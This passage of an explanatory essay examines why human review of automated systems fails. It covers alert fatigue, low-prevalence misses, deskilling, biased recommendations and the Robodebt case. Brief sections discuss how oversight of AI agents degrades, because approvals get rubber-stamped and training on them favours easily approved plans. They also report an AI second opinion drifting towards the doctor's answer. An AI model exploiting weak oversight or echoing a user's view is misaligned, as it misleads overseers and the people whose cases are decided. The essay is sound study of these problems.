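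The workers were paying attention to the tool. Of the reports it would flag, they sent 65% for investigation before it arrived and 77% afterwards. For other reports, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. They would have had no obvious reason to shift their effort towards high-scoring families if they had ignored the tool.

But workers were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when a report with the same correct score was displayed properly, which is the opposite of what blindly following the score would produce. The odds were about 1.7 times as high after Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because they were more likely to end with the county offering the family services or reopening an earlier case. When the fault removed a flag that should have appeared,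 workers investigated about as often as when the flag was there.

Scores that were too high had less effect. Workers were slightly more likely to investigate these reports, but the investigations were no less likely to lead to services. The result for 41 reports flagged by mistake is worrying. Workers investigated them more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, this is only a hint of automation bias. Workers may instead have doubted the flag but thought it wasn't worth going to a supervisor, in which case the approval rule was more of a problem than their trust in the score.

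The study's biggest weakness is that the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the features of the case, and families with scores that were too low may have been at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated. That would explain why workers investigated them more often than correctly scored families, and it means that the study cannot be used to estimate what share of errors the workers caught. It is still good evidence against the idea that workers blindly followed the scores, because a worker who looked only at the displayed number could not have known that these families were at higher risk. Most of the errors were also small, with only 10% of cases off by more than five points, so the study provides less evidence about how workers respond to badly wrong scores.

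The workers' judgement also affected who faced an investigation. After the county adopted the tool, workers investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, a gap of nine percentage points, the same as before. If the county had instead investigated the reports with the highest displayed scores, at the same overall rate, the gap would have been 15 points. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score more closely for one group than for the other. They attribute the smaller gap to the other information workers considered.

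Workers had plenty of such information. They had the details of the call, and the county's records still held the correct family history while the tool was calculating scores from zeros. Many had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records without it. A Polish counsellor was much less able to notice a wrong category, because she had just typed in most of the software's information about the person.

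## Why does review turn into a formality?

The Polish counsellor had little chance of spotting a wrong category, however careful she was. Other reviewers have good information but stop looking at it, or notice a mistake and decide that correcting it isn't worth the trouble. Some of these problems come from how people's attention works, and others from how an organisation sets up the job. An employer who confuses the two may send staff on a training course when they need more time or a different form.

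### Nothing to check the output against

Suppose 100 patients trigger alerts with the same risk score, and 14 of them will deteriorate today. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell which 14, so if she dismisses half of the alerts, she will on average dismiss seven of the 14 correct ones. She might as well respond to all 100 or to none, and whoever set the alert threshold has already made that choice.

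Seeing the patient's record helps a reviewer, but less so if the software uses the same record. She can still read a typed note that the software ignores, or notice an impossible value. But if a colleague entered an oxygen level of 88% instead of 98%, the error will mislead both her and the software. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, still had correct records to check.

A reviewer who relies on a system's summary of its own work has even less to go on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research on experienced programmers overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The programmers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The same system produces both the plan and the work, so reading the plan is not much of an independent check.

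The EDPS points out that reviewers may also defer because the data are too specialised for them to feel qualified to object. Deferring may be the right decision for a reviewer who is less reliable than the system, but then there is little point in asking her to review its output.

### Attention when errors are rare

Psychologists use "complacency" for a decline in how well people monitor an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. This is sensible to some extent, because a nurse with six patients should spend the least time on whatever usually works without her. But if the hospital is counting on her to catch the software's mistakes, she has good reasons to neglect that job.

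Experts also become complacent, and practice alone does not correct this. Parasuraman and Manzey similarly conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which produces two kinds of error. A nurse makes an error of omission if she overlooks a patient's symptoms because no alert has fired, and an error of commission if she gives an unnecessary treatment because a wrong alert recommended it.

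Reviewers face another difficulty when the system is usually right. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. If this effect carries over to reviewing a system's outputs, where the target is an error, someone who checks 10,000 outputs containing 100 errors would miss 30 of them instead of seven because errors are rare.

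*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to a change in response bias. People demand more evidence before they report a target, while their sensitivity stays about the same. Radiologists and airport security officers show a pattern similar to that of novices.

That is the right response to rarer errors when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as they were for Alice. It does harm when a miss is much worse, as when someone misses a weapon in a suitcase or a patient in danger.

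It is less clear what triggers the shift. In several of the experiments Caruso and colleagues describe, rarity made people more cautious only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Being told repeatedly that there was nothing to find presumably taught them to expect nothing. But *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found the effect even without feedback. In that study, 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches they were asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. Paid volunteers looking for letters at home have less reason to concentrate than a radiologist does, so mind wandering may matter less at work.

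The low-prevalence effect also suggests that the face-matching experiment by Edakoth and colleagues in one respect made false matches easier to catch than they are in practice, because most of its pairs showed different people. A reviewer who sees a false match once a month would probably catch a smaller share of them.

### Alerts that are usually wrong

Alert fatigue starts from the opposite problem, since most of the outputs are wrong and the reviewer has to notice the few that are right. A doctor who ignores such alerts may be acting quite reasonably. If *p* is the chance that an alert tells her about a problem she did not already know about, *b* is the time she would be willing to spend to find one such problem, and *k* is the time it takes to check an alert, then checking is worthwhile when

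*p* × *b* > *k*

In the earlier hospital example, 7.5% of alerts were correct. If checking each alert takes two minutes, staff spend about 27 minutes for each deteriorating patient they find, which seems well worth it. But if they were already aware of three-quarters of those patients, they spend about 107 minutes for each new one, and on a busy ward that leaves less time to care for other patients.

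Doctors complain about false alerts and redundant ones. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital where a sepsis alert appeared every time they opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62.5% said there were too many alerts and that this caused fatigue. Among the 67 who found the alert or its companion tool unhelpful, three-quarters said it fired for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% said it fired for patients already on treatment. Only 92 of the 673 trainees invited took part, and annoyed doctors were probably more likely to answer, so the true proportions may be lower.

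The design of the alert made the problem worse. A doctor could dismiss it by opening the chart, but it came back the next time. Recording why the patient did not need treatment would have silenced it for a while, but the screen did not mention this, and 45% of those who knew the alert were unaware of the ways to suppress it. Doctors therefore had good reason to just open the chart, which took the least thought and gave the hospital the least information.

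Dismissing alerts can be reasonable and still become a dangerous habit. A doctor who has learned that an alert is useless will stop reading it, so she will also dismiss the occasional correct one. If the hospital later improves the software, she may not notice.

### Agreeing can be cheaper

Reviewers trying to save effort can end up accepting everything or dismissing everything, depending on which response the form makes easier. Ignoring the system was easier in the Pennsylvania hospital, while agreeing with it was easier for the Polish counsellors, who had to justify every change.

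The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should consider for action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a rejection of a recommendation but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection. Privacy International argues that these rules, along with targets and backlogs, push officials towards accepting recommendations.

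The rule about explanations seems likely to have that effect. The longer period for changing a rejection could work either way. It gives an official more time to defer to the software, but it also makes rejecting less risky, because she can reverse a mistake.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's information rights regulator, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). Accepting a recommendation does not put it into effect, since an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office also maintains that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next and does not recommend whether to grant bail or approve an application.

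The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents and did not test how officials use the tool. The extra step after acceptance is a safeguard only if officials think again at that point, rather than treating it as data entry. According to Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. The rules Privacy International describes would allow this.

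An organization with no target for acceptances may still have one for completed cases, which can have much the same effect. Suppose an official has eight hours to deal with 40 cases, or 12 minutes each, and writing up a rejection takes another six minutes. If she rejects a quarter of the recommendations, she will finish about 35 cases. A colleague who accepts everything will finish all 40. A manager who counts only completed cases will think the colleague is better at the job, even if the manager never told anyone to accept a bad recommendation.

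### Who takes the blame

Overriding can also expose a reviewer to blame. If she overrides the software and is wrong, she has to explain why she thought she knew better, whereas if she follows it and is wrong, she can point out that anyone else would have done the same. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, suggests that clinicians may see agreement as the less risky choice for this reason.

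Agreeing with the system does not always protect the reviewer, however. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If a caseworker signs 40 recommendations a day and one of them seriously harms someone, her employer may point first to her signature.

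The threat of blame could make a reviewer check more carefully if she had the time and information to do so. Without them, she is responsible for recommendations she has no means of checking. Her manager may question an override the same week, while a scandal over a recommendation she accepted may come years later or never. Agreeing can therefore seem safer from day to day, even if the organisation will eventually blame her for it.

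An organisation has less reason to improve the review if the public and the courts accept that the reviewer was at fault, because it can then replace her and keep the same software, workload and form.

### Trust grows, and skill may fade

Reviewers who start out sceptical may come to trust an automated system long before it is reliable enough to justify that trust. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites research showing that people become less likely to question automation once they believe it is right at least 70% of the time. A system that is right 70% of the time is still wrong in 30% of cases.

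It is harder to establish whether reviewers also lose the skill to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The equipment switched the software on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

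Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This was a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they had already learned to search unaided.

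The most serious objection is that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried, rather than because they had lost skill. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The real increase may have been larger, because the later figure excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, information that would help test this explanation.

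Zhou also notes that the patients in the two periods differed. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection, since men are more likely to have adenomas. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should have reduced detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for every difference.

Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. On its face, this seems more likely to me than real forgetting, but the difference matters less to a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma.

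van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply to the study, call such a change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on software to mark polyps may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, which does harm only if nobody preserves the skills they need when the software fails. In their own response, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not as proof.

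A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of detection skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be chance. The software had not improved their detection either, so they may never have relied on it much.

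The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that abandons its software, but not one that keeps it and expects doctors to catch what it misses.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent repeatedly asks its user for approval, she gradually stops reading the requests. She also does less of the work herself, so she becomes worse at judging it. Developers may then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them, which favours plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right.

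The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. This reply is reasonable for agents but weaker for a ward alert that shows one score. The evidence for lasting damage is thin, since it includes people's own accounts of losing concentration and a brain-activity study of essay writing. The training loop is a prediction, though a similar one could affect fraud software that learns from reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers wrongly decline a certain kind of claim because the software flagged it, the next version will be more likely to flag such claims.

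### How the causes reinforce one another

A reviewer who checks less also finds fewer errors, which makes the system look better than it is. Alice's system is wrong 5% of the time, but with the best threshold for her ability she catches 16% of the errors and overrides only about 1.2% of outputs. If she takes her override rate as the system's error rate, she will require evidence about 80 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one before she overrides, and will catch only 3% of the errors. If she updates her estimate once more, she will catch about 0.1%. This decline happens without the system improving or Alice becoming lazy. Real reviewers sometimes hear about mistakes from patients or claimants, which would slow the decline, but many never learn what happened to the people whose cases they approved.

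Managers who see few overrides may mistakenly conclude that the software is reliable and give each reviewer more cases. Reviewers then have less time to look for errors, and the override rate falls again.

More diligent reviewers would solve only part of the problem. They would not accept a recommendation just to avoid writing an explanation, and they might risk blame to correct a mistake. But they would still miss more errors when errors are rare, and could still lose skills they no longer practise. They would also still lack time, information they cannot see, and authority that their manager has taken away.

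Faas, Kerstan et al. (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline cases or answers where the AI was likely to have awarded points wrongly. To do that, reviewers need to know where the system tends to fail, and they can rarely work this out from their own cases if they never learn which of their decisions were wrong.

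## Do reviewers catch the system's errors in controlled experiments?

Researchers who run an experiment know which outputs are wrong, usually because they planted the errors themselves. They can therefore measure the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, which a hospital or benefits office can rarely do.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then edited its recommendations so that it got 90% of the first ten sounds right, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of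 the last ten. In the last block, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further clue that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Half of the participants also classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, which indicates that the sounds had not become harder. From the second block onwards, participants were less accurate with the AI than this group was unaided.

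Participants also did poorly in the first block, where their 81% accuracy was below the AI's own 90%. Because only one recommendation in ten was wrong, they must have disagreed with between 10% and 21% of the correct ones, depending on how often they caught the errors.

A hospital might accept that loss to protect against a breakdown. The reviewers made results nearly nine percentage points worse while the AI was working and 58 points better when it failed completely. If all errors matter equally, the AI would have to be in that failed state for about 13% of cases before review did more good than harm, and few real systems can be that bad for that long.

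Noticing that the AI had become less reliable would be much more useful than correcting its errors one by one, because somebody could then switch it off. But only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline afterwards, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. By then the AI had been wrong about 20 of the 40 sounds. Participants' trust in it fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but so did their confidence in their own answers. Nobody told them which answers were right, so a doctor who kept disagreeing with the AI could not be sure whose answers were wrong.

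### Judging before seeing the answer

One popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who did this got 52% right in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap could be chance, so the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm and no evidence that it helps.

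Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, measured people's accuracy before and after they saw an AI's wrong answer. They asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge the probability that the defendants in three criminal cases were guilty, with a simulated AI that was wrong about one of them. On that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who gave their own judgement after seeing it. When the first group then saw the assessment and could revise their answers, their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the other group's 34% when responding to the same assessment. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the two groups again ended with similar accuracy. About 30% of each group correctly judged all three cases the AI got wrong.

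Few participants agreed with the AI. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 endorsed its wrong answer, while 58 gave the right one and 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. An override log would record 83% of participants as overriding the AI, but fewer than half of those overrides were right.

Some older results are more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the carbohydrate content of meals, in which people who judged before seeing the AI's advice were more accurate when the AI was wrong. In one of Green and Chen's experiments on pretrial risk, people were more accurate when they judged first than under any other arrangement tested.

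Whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing the AI's opinion seems to matter less when the AI is good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 American doctors on difficult diagnostic cases, using a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who judged first scored 82% and doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors achieved with their usual resources, but neither beat the AI alone, which scored close to 90%. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine percentage points.

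Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial tests whether doctors accept good advice but not whether they reject bad advice. They also noticed from the transcripts that the AI, when used as a second opinion, seemed to drift towards the doctor's answer despite instructions to analyse each case independently first. A doctor who then sees the AI agree may mistake this for independent confirmation.

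Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer leave a record of their first judgment, which in the Spanish experiments was often better than their final one. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person should examine the cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree, which would at least stop reviewers from giving up a correct answer without anyone noticing.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

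*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known medical experiment, which dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

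When the system's suggestion was right, about 80% of the radiologists' ratings were correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and even very experienced ones only 46%. The right suggestions probably helped the radiologists reach 80%, so the drop overstates how much the wrong ones reduced their accuracy compared with working alone. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer.

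Experience gave better protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI, which had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each group made only 30 of these readings with the AI and 30 without, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may be partly luck.

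A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations. They detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the software had missed when they read without AI, but only 39% when they read with it. The readers seem to have searched the images less well when they had AI. This differs from a ward alert that never fires, because the reader of a mammogram still has the whole image in front of her.

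Training does not reliably prevent the problem. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. Those who got suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who got the unmodified suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

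The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of recognising bad advice.

Radiologists can also rely too little on software. According to a conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its answers too little weight.

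### Biased recommendations

The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending found a similar reluctance. The EDPS cites it as evidence that overseers fail to stop discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices, each between two applicants. A third worked without AI, a third had a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

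The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the pattern algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. The AI still affected which applicants succeeded. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

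In one hiring experiment, participants overruled a fair AI and a discriminatory one equally often, so they were not using their power to overrule to correct discrimination. But they had little incentive to correct it, because they were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI than they did with their own choices. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about their views on fairness, though many real employers also reward recruiters for performance.

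Participants in an American experiment followed biased recommendations much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four of the candidates were qualified and had similarly good work histories. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The analysis covered 1,526 of these choices.

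Without AI, participants choosing job candidates favoured neither white nor non-white candidates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group's candidates for a high-status job, participants picked both of that group's candidates about 90% of the time, whichever group the AI favoured. With milder bias, based on the behaviour of real language models, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted towards them.

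Participants showed some signs of resistance. They followed the most extreme AI almost always, but not every time. Those who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status also seemed about 13% more likely to choose against stereotype, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

The European professionals probably followed the AI less because they had other reasons to prefer one applicant. They could see differences in age, education, income and interview score. The American participants were choosing between candidates who were about equally good, so even a weak hint from the AI could decide their choice, and following it seemed to have no downside.

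No single choice in the American experiment was clearly a mistake. Picking two qualified white candidates and one qualified Black candidate is defensible, and the discrimination appears only when the same pattern repeats across many choices. A reviewer who sees a few cases cannot reliably detect it, however alert she is, so someone has to check the totals.

### Small corrections to large errors

Another way to test reviewers is to let them adjust a naturally imperfect forecast. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 pupils, such as favourite subject and family background. They could take a forecast from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had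 to submit the forecast unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

Being able to adjust the model's predictions made people more willing to use it, and they chose it 73% of the time instead of 66%. It also made the final predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make adjustments.

Participants adjusted 63% of the forecasts, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But they adjusted the forecasts with the largest errors, those at least 26 percentile points off, less often than the forecasts with smaller errors (60% compared with 64%). They also moved those forecasts by less when they adjusted them (9.6 points compared with 11.3).

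Sele and Chugunova correctly conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake", but the experiment gave the reviewers very little information for spotting the model's errors. They had the same nine facts as the model, and a forecast is often badly wrong because a pupil is unusual in some way that those facts do not reveal. A teacher who knew the pupil might have corrected such a forecast. The harm was also small, at 0.6 of a percentile point, and an organisation might reasonably accept it if its staff would otherwise refuse to use an accurate model.

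### What the pooled results add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

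The average combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

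Vaccaro and colleagues use work by Cabrera and colleagues to show that human review can raise or lower an AI's accuracy depending on the task. The set-up was the same for both tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate in each. In classifying bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, and people working with the AI reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people working with the AI reached only 69%. To avoid lowering the AI's accuracy, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. They managed this with birds but not with hotel reviews, presumably because they knew what the birds looked like.

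Clinical studies show much the same pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 of them in 2025 and found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other, which is another reason to doubt that having reviewers judge first is a general solution.

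The comparison with AI alone is becoming more important as AI improves. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test on 56 difficult cases in which Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians. The physicians were not allowed to use colleagues, textbooks or the internet. If such a system were right in five cases out of six, a physician reviewing it could improve on its accuracy only if she were more than five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to change a right one to a wrong one. Most of her disagreements with it would probably be mistakes unless she had information that it lacked.

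Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors cite this test in a JAMA essay that Medical Economics summarises. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse. One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The argument fits the pooled results, but as they acknowledge, most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. It also relies on averages, which give little information about a sudden failure like the one in the heart-sound experiment.

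One reason to think people could contribute more than these averages suggest is that a fixed method can combine their answers with the AI's. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study in which such a method produced more accurate diagnoses than either clinicians or language models alone. The clinicians evidently knew things the models did not, even if clinicians are often bad at deciding when to insist on what they know.

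The other reason is that most experiments give people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by about the same amount. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, and the favourable estimate is based on 24 results, so the benefit of feedback is promising but not established.

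### Would reviewers do better at work?

The AI in these experiments was wrong much more often than most software an organisation would knowingly keep. It was wrong about 30% of the test mammograms, a third of the criminal cases and half of the heart sounds. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so reviewers at work probably catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did. Fewer errors would still get through in total, because there are fewer to miss. If reviewers miss 80% of errors, a system that is wrong 30% of the time leaves 24 wrong results in every 100 cases, while one that is wrong 1% of the time leaves fewer than one.

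Planted errors are also likely to be easier to spot than real ones, which is another reason to think the experiments overstate how well reviewers catch errors. For their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues removed ambiguous testimony so that the right verdict would be obvious. Real software often goes wrong on cases that are hard for people too.

The short sessions could bias the results either way. Participants had no time to learn where the AI was weak, which makes them look worse than experienced staff who find out how their cases ended. But they also had no time to become complacent after months of correct outputs. Complacency probably matters more for staff who never hear about outcomes, in which case the experiments overstate how well those staff catch errors.

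It is also hard to say whether real consequences would make reviewers catch more errors or fewer. A radiologist who knows that no patient is waiting may look less carefully than she would at work, and so miss more errors. But she also risks no blame for disagreeing with the system and does not have to justify herself to a manager. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a Catalan prison tool whose validators reportedly accept at least 95% of its ratings. In their experiment, only 17% of the first group of participants accepted the AI's wrong answer. The comparison is rough because the Catalan figure includes correct ratings, but disagreeing is probably much easier in a laboratory than in a prison service.

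The best reason to expect real reviewers to catch more errors than experimental participants is that they may have more information. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had a recording and a few details about the patient, but they had no vital signs and could not examine anyone. A doctor at the bedside may know much more than the software, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did. For a reviewer who sees only what the software sees, the experiments' poor results are probably a fair guide to how well she would do.

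## At what point did review fail in documented cases?

Experiments start with a case already in front of a reviewer, but in practice an organisation may never show the reviewer the case, or may ignore the reviewer's decision.

### Debts raised from an average

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to a summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which assumes that a person earned their income evenly over a long period, such as a year.

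Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. Her A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The average makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming the benefit, so she seems to owe money even though she reported everything correctly.

Anyone who looked at her payslips would see the mistake. But the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which APRA, Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, summarises the inquiry. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of the automation as business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

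Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal later reviewed some of the debts and rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. They had the information and authority that real review requires, but each decision settled only one person's debt. The department kept using income averaging for everyone else, including people who never appealed.

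The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who took the inquiry's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". This is right but incomplete, because an official who had to approve each averaged debt would have changed little unless she could also get the payslips and cancel the debt.

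### A high score without a reason

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were inaccurate. Officials then checked high-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty reports that they received no information about why a score was high.

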